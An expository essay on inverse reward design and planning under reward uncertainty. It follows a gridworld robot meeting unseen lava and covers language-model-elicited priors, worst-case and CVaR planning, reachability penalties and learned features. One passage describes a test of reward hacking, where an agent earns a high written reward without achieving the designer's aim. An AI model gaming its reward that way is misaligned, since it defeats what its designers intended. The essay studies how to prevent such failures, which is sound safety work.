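A general prior for unfamiliar things treats lava and gravel alike, although almost anyone knows that lava is worse. Language models encode much of this kind of knowledge, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 use them to supply it, but this is not yet the standard approach. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), for example, still starts from a normal distribution with mean 0 for every reward weight, and with that prior Rob would cross the lava.

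Some of the new methods use the language model only to identify which features are relevant. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm learns from demonstrations how to hand over a coffee mug. A language model takes an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of 19 measurements matter. Training then penalises the reward model if its output changes with any of the others. The method beat earlier ones by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

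This works well for ignoring distractions, but it could be dangerous with lava. If the instruction was about grass and the language model marked lava as irrelevant, training would push lava's effect on the reward towards zero. Rob would then cross the lava more confidently than if he had no prior information.

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses relevance to set the width of the prior over each feature's weight. When a person corrects a semi-autonomous car and says something like "Stay far from the cones!", a first call to a language model picks out the relevant features. Their weights get a wide normal prior, and the rest get a narrow one. Each prior is centred on the current estimate, so this step alone would not make an expected-reward planner avoid anything. A second call outputs the size and direction of a proposed change to each weight, along with a confidence. The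 combined method cut the error in the learned rewards by over 70% compared with the baselines. But the proposed changes come from interpreting a remark, so the method needs a person present to comment.

A language model can also propose a weight for each feature, as in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), where it is given a description of the environment and a goal such as driving fast without leaving the track. An agent trains with those weights, and the language model revises them based on the results, for five rounds. If the track had no lava, the results could not correct a bad weight for lava, no matter how many rounds there were.

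In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) go further and have GPT-5 write a whole reward function as code. They keep this function fixed as a prior and learn a correction to it from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. The GPT-5-written prior was the best of the three kinds they tried on simulated robot-arm tasks.

It did less well on a simulated walking robot. GPT-5 correctly chose to reward forward speed, upright posture and height, but it added them together, while the benchmark's own reward multiplies posture by speed. A robot that stood still at the right height could therefore collect half the available reward, and the learned correction had to undo this before the robot could learn to walk.

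### Sign and size

More direct evidence of what information language models contain about weights comes from statistics, where researchers prompt them for priors over regression coefficients. A coefficient measures how strongly a feature, such as floor area, affects an outcome, such as the price of a house. Like a reward weight, it has a sign and a size.

In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) test such priors when the population changes between training and use, a problem similar to Rob's. They start from an earlier finding that language models often get the direction of an effect right but are bad at stating how uncertain they are. They therefore ask a model for the coefficients many times, average the answers, and use the training data to set how strongly to trust the result. The priors improved predictions on four of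 five datasets, by up to 7.9%. Tests with randomly flipped signs and with priors moved to the wrong features confirmed that the benefit depended on the content of the answers. Some individual priors made predictions worse.

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, separate sign from size more cleanly. They made up three problems whose true coefficients follow from known formulas in physics and economics, and described each setting to a small Google model without giving the formula. The model got the sign of every active coefficient right and gave a mean of exactly zero to every variable with no effect, but it got the sizes of the active coefficients wrong.

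The stated uncertainty was worse. The ranges that should have contained 95% of the true coefficients contained between 10% and 100% of them, depending on the problem. Asking again did not help, because the errors were nearly the same across repeated answers, rephrased prompts and models from two companies. When they hid the names of the features, Claude Opus 4.7 returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 every time. A language model could therefore help Rob when a feature has a meaningful name like "lava", but probably not when it is just called "feature 4".

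Knowing the sign of lava's weight may not be enough to keep Rob off the lava. Suppose he starts with the normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, then learns from a language model that lava is bad. He rules out all positive weights, which moves the mean to about −4.0. This is still above −5, so he crosses. With a standard deviation of 10, the mean would have moved to about −8.0, and he would have gone around. Once Rob knows the sign, the width of the original prior determines how bad he expects lava to be. He therefore also needs the weight's size, which language models supply less reliably.

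Zou and Liu's remedy is to keep the language model's means but estimate the width of the prior from the data. In a test with randomly chosen coefficients, where the model's guesses were bound to be wrong, this cut the harm about four-fold. It would not do the same for lava, because the method uses a single width for all the coefficients. Rob's data on dirt and grass would determine the width of lava's prior, while its mean would stay where the language model had put it. If that mean were −2, he would cross the lava, and if it were −20, he would go around, however much training data he had.

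## Planning for the worst plausible reward

Rob could instead judge each route by how badly it might turn out. The mean of lava's weight is then not enough, because two priors with the same mean can have very different worst cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan this way by drawing sample reward functions from the posterior and having the robot take the path whose lowest reward across the samples is highest.

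### Two worst-case rules

Their paper gives two versions of the rule. In the first, the robot finds the worst sample for each path as a whole:

choose the path ξ with the highest value of minᵢ [ wᵢ·φ(ξ) ]

In the second, it finds the worst sample separately for each step:

choose the path ξ with the highest value of Σₜ minᵢ [ wᵢ·φ(sₜ) ]

Here wᵢ stands for the weights in sample i, and φ(sₜ) for the features of the cell the robot occupies at step t.

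The per-step rule is more cautious because it can combine the worst parts of different samples. Suppose Rob meets lava and ice for the first time and has only two samples. One gives lava −6 and ice +2, and the other gives lava +2 and ice −6. A path across one cell of each totals −4 under either sample, so the whole-path rule scores it at −4. The per-step rule takes the −6 for lava from one sample and the −6 for ice from the other, so it scores the path at −12. If the only alternative is eight cells of dirt, at −8 in total, Rob crosses under the whole-path rule and goes around under the per-step rule.

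Before their main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several ways of planning, and the choice between these two rules made the biggest difference. The per-step rule was substantially more robust. They suspect this is because they had only a limited set of samples. Under the whole-path rule, a single sample has to contain the worst case for every kind of cell, whereas the per-step rule requires only one bad sample for each kind, anywhere in the set.

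A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a path crosses three unfamiliar terrains, and each sample has a 10% chance of giving each terrain a very low weight, independently of the others. The chance that a sample gives all three a very low weight is 0.1%, so a set of 100 samples has only about a 10% chance of containing such a sample. The chance that each terrain gets a very low weight in at least one of the 100 samples, not necessarily the same one, is over 99.9%.

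The per-step rule is also easier to compute because it gives each cell a fixed worst-case reward, which an ordinary planner can use. The whole-path rule cannot assign each cell a worst-case reward in advance, so it needs a different method, such as linear programming.

### How far Rob will go to avoid lava

In the detour example, the short route crosses 4 dirt cells and 1 lava cell, and the long route crosses 9 dirt cells. Only lava's weight is uncertain, so the two rules give the same result. Rob takes the long route if the lowest sampled weight for lava is below −5.

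With a normal prior of mean 0, the lowest weight depends on the standard deviation and on how many samples Rob draws:

| Number of samples | Expected lowest weight, in standard deviations | Standard deviation at which this reaches −5 | Standard deviation needed for a detour of 100 extra cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.54 | 3.2 | 65 |
| 100 | −2.51 | 2.0 | 40 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | 1.5 | 31 |

With a standard deviation of 5, Rob now usually goes around, although he crossed with the same prior when he maximised expected reward. But if he draws only 10 samples, there is an 18% chance that none is below −5, in which case he still crosses. With 100 samples, that chance is about one in 30 million.

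The number of samples therefore determines how cautious Rob is. If he could draw unlimited samples from a normal prior, the lowest sample would keep falling, and he would accept a detour of any length.

A prior with fixed limits has the opposite problem. If the limits are −1 and +1, no sample makes lava worse than dirt, so Rob crosses the lava no matter how many samples he draws. Worst-case planning relies on the spread of the prior, so it cannot guard against serious harm that the prior rules out.

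### What to compare the worst case with

The evidence from training determines rewards only up to an additive constant. The constants don't affect Rob's choice when he maximises expected reward, because they raise or lower the expected reward of every route equally, but they can change his choice when he plans for the worst case.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a choice between two actions. Suppose the first action is worth 3 under one candidate reward and 5 under another, and the second is worth 1 and 6. The worst cases are 3 and 1, so a cautious agent picks the first action. Now subtract the second action's features from both actions. The second action is then worth 0 under both candidates, and the first is worth 2 under one and −1 under the other. The first action's worst case is now −1, so the agent picks the second. The subtraction moved the zero point of each candidate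 reward without changing the difference between the actions.

The same shift can send Rob across the lava. Suppose all the candidates assign 0 to the short route. The long route is then worth −5 minus the weight of lava, so its value is lowest when that weight is highest. With 10 samples and a standard deviation of 5, the highest sampled weight will be about +7.7, so the worst case for the long route is about −12.7. The short route's worst case is 0, so Rob crosses the lava to avoid missing a possible reward.

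Hadfield-Menell ran into this problem. He told Filan that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed", and that it took him a long time to find out why. He was sampling with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves in small random steps from one candidate reward to the next. The evidence did not constrain the constant, so it drifted during sampling. If it drifts so far that one sample gives every route 40 less than the others do, that sample is the worst for every route, and Rob plans with it alone, even if it treats lava as good.

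Hadfield-Menell first suggested that the constants would also spoil expected-reward planning. Filan objected that they would cancel out even with ten samples, and Hadfield-Menell accepted that this might be right.

The solution was to choose a reference point, meaning a state, path or average that has the same value under every candidate reward. This choice also determines what the robot falls back on when it is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell argued that the designer has to specify this fallback because the robot cannot work it out for itself.

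He and his colleagues tried three reference points. The first was the **start state**. If Rob starts on dirt, dirt is worth 0 under every sample, and every other cell is scored by how much better or worse than dirt it is. When the samples disagree strongly about the other cells, Rob stays where he is. This is safe, but it may stop him from doing his job. If every path in training ends at the target, Rob has no evidence about the target's weight, and one sample that puts the target below dirt is enough to keep him where he started.

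The second was the **training feature counts**, the features the robot would collect by following the proxy in the training environment. An uncertain robot then tries to repeat what it did in training. Suppose Rob's training route was nine dirt cells ending at the target. The long route is worth 0 under every sample, because the target's weight cancels, and the short route is worth 5 plus the weight of lava. If the sampled weights for lava are −10, 0 and +10, the short route is worth −5 in the worst case, which is less than 0, so Rob takes the long route.

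The third was the **log normalizer**, which compares each path with all the others that are possible under the same reward:

cᵢ = log ∫ exp( wᵢ·φ(ξ) ) dξ

Subtracting cᵢ from a path's reward gives the log of the probability that a maximum-entropy demonstrator with weights wᵢ would take that path. Rob looks for a path that compares fairly well with the alternatives under every sample. If the two routes are the only ones and the sampled weights are again −10, 0 and +10, the worst score is about −5 for the short route and −15 for the long one. Rob crosses, because going around would be far worse than crossing if lava were worth +10. This reference point counts a missed opportunity as a loss, so when the samples are symmetric around 0, it protects him no better than expected reward did.

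In the preliminary comparison, the training feature counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because their test maps were so similar to their training maps that the robot could usually find a route like one from training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

### Two tests in Lavaland

In the main experiment, they combined this kind of planning with each way of approximating the normalizer, and compared the results with those of the robot that optimized the proxy reward as written.

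The simplest version tests for side effects. The literal robot might drive straight through lava, depending on how the random proxy weighted it. The cautious robot avoided the lava because its samples included rewards under which lava was very bad.

The version with two sensors that disagree about lava tests reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high written reward without achieving what the designer wanted. With the example weights used earlier, a lava cell could be worth −3 or +10, depending on which sensor carries the weight. The true target is worth +10 either way, because both sensors recognise it. The true target is therefore better in the worst case, so Rob heads there. In the experiment, the cautious robot entered the lava cells less often than the literal one.

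Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that their method reliably avoids both problems when each feature indicates a type of terrain. But they chose the planning method by testing the options on these same two sets of features, so the final results probably overstate its performance a little. The failure rate also counts only entries into lava, so a robot that never left the start would have had a perfect score.

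### The pot of gold

*Inverse Reward Design* itself raises the main objection to worst-case planning. The robot avoids bad things like lava, but it also avoids good things it has never seen, such as a giant pot of gold. If neither lava nor gold appeared in training, Rob has the same prior for both and treats them alike. If the unfamiliar cell on the short route is gold with a true weight of +50, he gets 55 less reward by going around it.

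Cautious planning can make a robot ignore its goal, not just miss a few opportunities. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) tested two cautious rules on 12-by-12 gridworlds. One used the per-step worst case, with 10 or 100 samples. The other subtracted the reward's variance, multiplied by 1 or 100, from its average. In the two examples shown, one with 100 samples and the other with a multiplier of 100, the robot preferred to stay near its starting point. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and attributes it to the robot putting too much weight on certainty.

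A variance multiplier of 1 gave the best combination of reward and certainty of the four settings. But the robot still took very safe routes with much lower rewards while it was unsure of the true reward. This loss disappeared abruptly at about the time a robot that maximised expected reward also began to behave optimally, when caution was no longer needed.

Subtracting the variance has another flaw, which the worst-case rules do not share. Suppose Rob knows that a new terrain is worth either 0 or +20, with equal probability. It is better than dirt in both cases. But its average is 10 and its variance is 100, so with a multiplier of 1 it scores −90, and Rob will take a very long detour to avoid it. Liampas describes a more extreme case, in which a robot with a large enough multiplier does something harmful because it is certain of the reward for that action but uncertain of the reward for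 everything its designer intended.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a robot that does exactly what its designer wants can score poorly by a cautious standard. Its robots learned from demonstrations that covered at most 25 states of a gridworld, which left many states where the reward might be negative. The paper scored the truly optimal policy by its average result over the worst 10% of plausible rewards. The policy did poorly because it did not avoid the uncertain states.

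Filan asked Hadfield-Menell why one would plan in any way other than by maximising expected reward. Hadfield-Menell replied that, in practice, this would not differ much from following the proxy literally. Risk aversion, he said, accounts for catastrophic failures without requiring anyone to specify how likely they are. The designer no longer has to choose the probability and size of a disaster, but must still choose the spread of the prior and the number of samples, which determine how long a detour Rob will accept.

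He also argued that planning is only one part of an intelligent system. If the planner works with a simplified picture of the world, planning conservatively may give better results on average than planning as if that picture were completely accurate. The paper expresses the hope that robots will ask the designer about unfamiliar things instead of always avoiding them.

### Blending caution with expected reward

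A more moderate answer to the objection gives weight to both the worst outcomes and the average. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A self-driving car should treat a strange object in the road as a hazard, but a vacuum cleaner can be less cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern. As an example of excessive caution, they cite the lava paper, whose robot won't cross a patch of red floor because it could be lava.

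Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

λ × E[ψ] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[ψ]

Here ψ measures how well the policy does, and its value depends on the candidate reward. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average of ψ over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. When λ is 1, the agent maximises the expected value of ψ, and when λ is 0, it considers only those worst outcomes.

In the detour example, with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the average of the worst 5% of lava weights is about −10.3. Rob therefore crosses if λ is above about 0.52 and goes around otherwise. Drawing more samples makes this calculation more accurate without making him more cautious, which is an advantage over taking the single worst sample. But the calculation still depends on the tail of the posterior, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found signs that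 its approximation was less accurate there than at the mean.

Brown and colleagues illustrate the effect of λ with a factory that can replace ageing machine parts at a known kind of cost, or do nothing and risk damage. Doing nothing is cheaper on average, but its cost has a long tail. When λ is 1, the policy never replaces a part. When λ is 0, it always replaces parts in the last of four stages of wear, and sometimes in the two stages before it.

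Their second experiment is closer to Rob's situation. A robot has to reach the corner of a grid with red and white cells, and the only demonstration stays on white. The robot infers that red is probably worse than white, but it can't tell how much worse. It then has to choose between a shortcut through red and a longer way around.

With λ at 0, the robot's choice depended on the reference point. When ψ was the policy's total reward, the robot took a short cut through one red cell, because white cells might also be costly and the longer route crosses more of them. When ψ was the difference between the policy's reward and the demonstrator's, the robot avoided all red cells. The demonstrator had crossed only white cells, so comparing against it made the cost of white matter less and the cost of red matter more. This second version is much like using the training feature counts. As λ rose, the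 robot using it also became willing to take the short cut.

BROIL requires fairly little computation. Once they had the samples, Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 3,600 cells in about two minutes on a laptop. But BROIL needs a full model of the environment with a limited number of states. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) removed this restriction in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* by training the policy through trial and error, with extra weight on the reward functions under which the policy currently does badly.

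One of their experiments is almost exactly a test of an unseen feature. A simulated arm with two joints learns to reach a target from five comparisons between demonstrations. The table also has a marked region that no demonstration enters and that is never near the target. The learned weight for that region could be anything from −1 to +1. In the tests, the region sometimes lies between the arm and the target.

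The mean of the learned weights for the region happened to be positive. An arm that planned with the mean reward spent an average of 13.5 of its 200 steps in the region, and one that used the single best-fitting reward spent 28.4. With λ at 0.15, the cautious arm spent 1.7 steps there. It spent 102 steps at the target, against 94.5 for the arm with the mean reward. Results varied too much between runs for this difference to mean much, but avoiding the unknown region had no obvious drawback here.

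Two older imitation methods also spent little time in the region, about 2 steps each. But they reached the target so rarely that they averaged only about 5 steps at the target. A low rate of entering dangerous places is therefore weak evidence by itself that a method works.

Another experiment partly answers the worry about robots that never leave home. A robot learned from three comparisons that it should pick up litter and stay out of a grey border. The demonstrations also misleadingly suggested that being in the white area was good in itself. Robots using methods that relied on this suggestion collected between 1.6 and 2.6 pieces of litter. The cautious robot collected 8.4 and hardly ever entered the grey border. Some of its candidate rewards gave time in the white area zero or negative value, so doing nothing was also a risk. Caution leads to inaction only if the agent is sure that inaction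 is safe, an assumption built into the start-state reference point.

The designer still has to choose λ. For the litter robot, Javed and colleagues report the best value they tried, 0.8, but a designer who has never seen the lava cannot use lava to tune λ. Very low values also made training unstable. In a navigation task, the policy with λ = 0 did worse than the one with λ = 0.2, both on average and in the worst cases.

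### Mud instead of lava

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to a wheeled robot in a realistic simulation of a village. A person drove the robot around an area with asphalt and grass, almost always staying on the asphalt. The robot then had to cross areas that also contained mud, which was absent from the demonstrations.

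The method fixes one set of weights before deployment, so planning takes much less computation than comparing many reward functions while the robot is operating. It measures the uncertainty of each weight by its entropy, scaled so that 1 means complete uncertainty. If the entropy is above a threshold, the robot uses the lowest allowed value for that weight. Otherwise, it uses the average.

They tried the method with a nearly uniform prior and with an informed prior that ranked the terrains in advance. The baseline was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which left mud at its starting weight of 0. Since it gave grass a weight of about −0.3, the baseline robot preferred mud to grass. The figures are averages over five runs:

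| Test | Mud, uniform prior | Mud, informed prior | Mud, baseline | Path length, uniform prior | Path length, informed prior | Path length, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 6% | 31% | 336 | 343 | 327 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 436 | 431 | 267 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 455 | 493 | 465 |

The mud columns give the share of the journey spent in mud. Both versions of the method avoided mud completely in two of the three tests. In the second test this made the route over 60% longer, but in the third the robot with the uniform prior avoided the mud and still took a slightly shorter route than the baseline.

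These results are good, but they are not really evidence for the cautious rule, because it never came into effect. The threshold was 0.99, and the entropy of mud's weight was 0.98 with the uniform prior and 0.80 with the informed one, so the robot used the average weight for mud in both cases. The allowed weights were −2, −1, 0 and +1, which average −0.5, so a robot with no evidence about mud would already have expected it to be bad. The robot avoided mud mainly because its prior had a negative mean, just as Rob avoids lava if his prior mean is low enough.

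With a threshold of 0.95 and the uniform prior, the rule does take effect and gives both mud and grass a weight of −2. The robot then no longer distinguishes the terrain its demonstrator avoided from the terrain its demonstrator never saw.

### Penalties on irreversible change

Penalties on actions that Rob cannot undo can keep him out of the lava without any uncertainty about the reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how easily an agent can get from its current state x to another state y:

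R(x; y) = the highest achievable value of E[ γᴺ ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach y, and γ is a number just below 1. If γ is 0.9, a state that Rob can return to in 3 steps has a reachability of about 0.73, and a state he can never return to has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, reachability is the probability that he can get back at all. The agent receives a penalty when its actions make states less reachable than they would be from a baseline state.

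If lava destroys Rob, the penalty for entering it is large, even if Alice's reward function gives lava a high positive weight. Unlike worst-case planning, this method does not make Rob avoid a pot of gold merely because it is new. If he can put the gold back, the penalty for picking it up is small or zero.

To apply the penalty, though, Rob has to know what lava will do to him. Inverse reward design usually assumes that the robot can predict the effects of its actions and is uncertain only about their value. Filan suggested a version of the story that fits this assumption better, in which the robot drives through the lava unharmed but a person who touches it gets burned. Rob can still return to almost every earlier state after leaving the lava, so a reachability penalty gives him little reason to stay out unless his model also includes the burn. A robot that is uncertain about lava's reward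 weight and plans for the worst stays out in either case.

*Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) reduces the need for a model by learning which changes are hard to reverse. It trains a function that tends to rise when the agent makes such a change, and it lowers the agent's reward as the function rises. This would help only if the agent's experience included something like lava, but Rob's training maps had none.

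## Hazards the proxy reward has no feature for

In the examples so far, some feature has distinguished lava from everything else. Rob had either a counter for lava cells or two sensors that gave conflicting readings for them. A designer who forgets that lava exists will not build a lava counter, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that assuming one is unrealistic. The two harder versions of Lavaland drop the assumption.

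Without a lava counter, Rob's chances of avoiding the hazard depend on how it affects his other measurements. A latent hazard still alters the raw data, as when a camera registers an unusual colour. Other hazards, such as an odourless gas leak, leave every measurement as it would be on safe ground. Inverse reward design can sometimes make Rob wary of latent hazards, but not of hazards that leave his measurements unchanged.

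### Two ways to write the proxy

In the harder versions, Rob cannot observe a cell's terrain type and instead sees 50 numbers for each cell. These numbers come from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and covariance depend on the terrain, so two dirt cells give similar but not identical observations. A path's feature counts are the totals of each number over its cells.

Alice wants the target to be worth +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and she has forgotten about lava. Rob can't observe the terrain types, so she has to express these values through his measurements. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two ways of doing this.

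One approach uses the raw observations directly. It fits a linear regression to the rewards Alice had in mind for 1,000 sampled observations of dirt, grass and target. The resulting 50 weights, one for each measurement, are the proxy reward.

The other uses a classifier, which labels each cell as dirt, grass or target and has no label for anything else. The proxy then gives the cell the reward for its label. This is closer to the original story, in which Alice trained a perception system to recognise terrain.

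As an example, suppose the average observations of dirt, grass and target are lists of numbers, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and two lists are at right angles if the products of their matching entries add up to zero. Suppose also that a lava cell's observation is the sum of 0.2 times the dirt average, 0.3 times the grass average, 0.4 times the target average, and a remainder at right angles to all three.

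The regression values this cell at

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.36

This ignores the remainder, roughly as a regression would, because none of the rewards it was fitted to depended on the remainder. A robot that takes the proxy literally would therefore prefer lava to dirt.

The classifier labels the lava cell as the target because the cell looks slightly more like the target than like grass or dirt. The proxy therefore gives the cell +1, and a robot that takes the proxy literally would drive to the lava as if it were the target. If the cell had looked a little more like grass, the proxy would have given it −0.2.

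### The part of lava that is new

Rob can do better by asking which other rewards Alice might have meant. Let x be lava's average observation. It has two parts:

x = x_known + x_new

Here x_known is the combination of the dirt, grass and target averages that comes closest to x. What is left over is x_new, and it is at right angles to all three averages. For any candidate weights w, the reward of a lava cell splits in the same way:

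w·x = w·x_known + w·x_new

If observations vary very little within each terrain, the feature counts of every training path are a combination of the average observations for dirt, grass and target, the only terrains it crosses. Rob can add to w any list of numbers at right angles to all three averages without changing the reward of any training path. Each such list is an unidentified direction, like the weight of an absent feature. With 50 measurements and three known terrains, there are 47 independent unidentified directions.

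Alice's proxy can therefore give Rob evidence about w·x_known but not about w·x_new, which depends only on the prior. If the prior for each weight is an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then w·x_new is also normal with mean 0, and its standard deviation is

σ × (length of x_new)

In the example, x_new has a length of about 0.84 if the whole observation has length 1. If σ is 1 and the training evidence fixes the rewards of the three known terrains exactly, Rob expects the lava cell to be worth 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.84, so he gives it a 25% chance of being worse than grass. In practice, the evidence would leave some uncertainty about w·x_known. If w·x_known had a standard deviation of 0.3, the total standard deviation would rise only to 0.89, because the variances of independent quantities add.

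The mean of 0.36 is the same as the value from the regression. If Rob maximises expected reward, he drives onto the lava just as the literal robot does. The extra spread affects his choice only if he plans cautiously, for example by scoring each cell at its lowest reward across 100 samples. The table keeps the familiar part of the observation fixed and varies the length of the new part:

| Length of the new part | Standard deviation of lava's reward | Expected lowest reward in 100 samples | Where a cautious Rob ranks lava |
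|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 | between target and dirt |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | about equal to dirt |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.14 | between dirt and grass |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.90 | below grass |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | −1.75 | below grass |

So lava's new part has to be long enough to outweigh whatever value lava gets from resembling familiar terrain. The width of the prior, σ, matters just as much. With a new part of length 0.84, Rob ranks lava below grass only if σ is above about 0.27.

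Both of the simpler versions of Lavaland fit this account. In one, a lava counter reads 1 on lava and 0 elsewhere, so lava has no familiar part and a new part of length 1. Its reward therefore has the full spread of the prior. In the other, which has two sensors, lava's familiar part is half a grass cell plus half a target cell, and its new part is the disagreement between the sensors, which also has length 1. With the earlier weights of −3 for grass and +10 for the target, the familiar part contributes a reward of 3.5. If the prior for each weight has a standard deviation of 10, lava's reward is centered on 3.5 with a standard deviation of 10.

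Having many measurements helps distinguish lava from the known terrains. If lava's average observation pointed in a random direction among 50 dimensions, only about 6% of its squared length would fall within the three dimensions that the known terrains occupy. The part outside those three dimensions would be about 97% as long as the whole observation. Hadfield-Menell (2021) repeats these experiments in his thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, and describes the method as embedding the designer's incentives in a higher-dimensional space. He presents this as a way around the assumptions behind a theorem earlier in the thesis about the harm an agent can do by optimising an incomplete objective.

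### The same result in neural networks

The same mathematics applies to neural networks, where it is usually considered a defect. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues studied networks that keep a posterior over their weights instead of a single best setting. They prove that if the training inputs never vary in some direction, the posterior for the first-layer weights in that direction equals the prior. Their theorem assumes independent normal priors with mean 0, as in Rob's example.

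The simplest example is a set of images of handwritten digits in which some pixels near the border are always black. A Bayesian network's weights on those pixels remain random draws from the prior, like the weight on lava when the training environment contains none. If noise later lights up the border, those random weights disturb the prediction. An ordinary network, which uses a single best setting of its weights, avoids this because standard training pushes unused weights towards zero. In one test on pixelated photographs, the Bayesian network got 44% right and the ordinary one 69%, although the Bayesian network had done better on clean images.

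Izmailov and colleagues wanted predictions that stay accurate under such changes, so they designed a prior with very little variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary. It improved accuracy on most of the corrupted images. The same prior would be dangerous for Rob. Random weights on unfamiliar measurements are a nuisance in a digit classifier, but they are Rob's only warning about the lava. The prior would shrink the standard deviation of w·x_new almost to zero, leaving him confident that the lava is worth about 0.36.

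### Variation within a terrain

The geometric account assumed that all dirt cells look nearly alike. In the experiment, each terrain has its own covariance, so its cells vary, and some of that variation may lie in the direction of x_new.

Suppose the known cells vary in that direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. If they vary independently, a weight of 1 in that direction would change the total for a ten-cell path by about 0.3, as much as replacing one grass cell with a dirt cell. Alice's proxy now gives Rob a little evidence about the weight.

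If the standard deviation were 1, the same weight would change the path's total by about 3. Rob would reason that if Alice had cared about this direction, her proxy would have steered him by it. Her regression gave it almost no weight because she had the same reward in mind for every dirt cell, so Rob would conclude that the true weight is also close to zero.

That conclusion is reasonable for dirt, but Rob would apply it to lava too. Lava's new part has a length of 0.84, which is no greater than the ordinary variation between dirt cells, so lava would not stand out to him. More varied training maps can therefore make him less cautious about lava, even though none of those maps contained any.

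### What happened in the experiments

With the proxy based on raw observations, the cautious robot avoided the lava, with results much like those in the two simpler versions. The classifier version was much harder for every method Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, both the literal robot and the cautious robot with either approximation of the normalizer. They don't distinguish between the two approximations when discussing this version.

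The bar chart of failure rates has an axis that runs to 0.4 for the simpler versions and 0.8 for the harder ones, which suggests that at least one robot in the classifier version entered lava in more than 40% of runs.

In one respect, the harder versions are a fairer test, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had tuned their planning rule only on the simpler ones.

They give separate reasons why the literal robot and the cautious one did worse with a classifier. For the literal robot, the classifier labels each cell before the proxy assigns a reward, so it is fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. If there are five lava cells and each independently has a one-in-three chance of being mislabeled this way, the chance of at least one such error is 87%. A single mislabeled cell nearby is enough to lead a robot seeking the highest reward into lava.

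The cautious robot has a harder inference problem. Its candidate true rewards are linear in the 50 raw measurements, but its behaviour in training came from the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those measurements. The robot has to find linear weights that roughly match this behaviour and work out how uncertain they are. Matching weights are much easier to find for a proxy fitted by regression, because that proxy is itself linear in the raw measurements.

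Rob could avoid the mismatch by considering only rewards defined on the three labels, but then he could not detect lava, because a lava cell labelled as the target would have the target's reward under every candidate. Mindermann and colleagues point out that the set of possible true rewards can differ from the set of proxies a designer can choose from. With a classifier the two sets have to differ, since Alice writes rewards for three labels and Rob needs to consider rewards that depend on measurements the labels leave out.

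### Lava that looks like a mixture

The method fails completely when x_new is zero. Suppose lava's average observation is exactly halfway between those of dirt and the target. Every candidate that gives dirt +0.1 and the target +1 must then give lava +0.55. A wider prior doesn't help, because there is no new part for it to act on, and neither do more samples, because they all agree. Rob therefore considers lava better than dirt, and he is as sure of this as he is of the rewards for dirt and the target.

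The error comes from assuming that rewards are linear, which means that a terrain whose measurements are halfway between those of two others must have the average of their rewards. If lava's true reward is −10, no candidate gives all three terrains their correct values, so Rob's posterior cannot include the true reward function. Better evidence about dirt and the target only makes him more certain of a wrong one.

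This becomes more likely as Rob gets to know more kinds of terrain. Suppose their average observations are linearly independent, so none is a combination of the others. With 25 known terrains and 50 measurements, the new part of a random observation would be about 71% as long as the whole. With 50 known terrains it would be zero, because every observation would be a combination of familiar ones. A robot that has met many harmless things could then assign a definite value to anything, including lava.

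### Red, green and blue

This limit arises almost immediately when a camera reports only the red, green and blue values of each cell. In this example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doubted that any linear reward would describe what Alice wants.

The colours in their own maps show why. The target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. On a screen, pure yellow is pure red plus pure green, so any linear reward without a constant term must satisfy

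reward(yellow) = reward(red) + reward(green)

If the target is worth +1 and grass −0.2, lava has to be worth +1.2, so Rob would conclude with certainty that lava is better than the target. Starting from the true values of lava and grass is no better, because if lava is worth −10 and grass −0.2, the target has to be worth −10.2.

A constant term would give the reward one more adjustable number, which might let it score one more terrain independently of the others. But with only three colour values, a linear reward still could not do this for many terrains.

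The camera registers the difference between red and yellow, but the linear reward cannot use it. For Rob to treat lava separately, someone would have to add a feature, such as one that is high for red cells and zero for yellow and green ones.

### Hazards in learned representations

Modern systems usually pass raw measurements through a neural network and apply a linear reward to the network's internal activations, which serve as learned features. Whether Rob can detect lava then depends on whether those activations differ between lava and other terrain.

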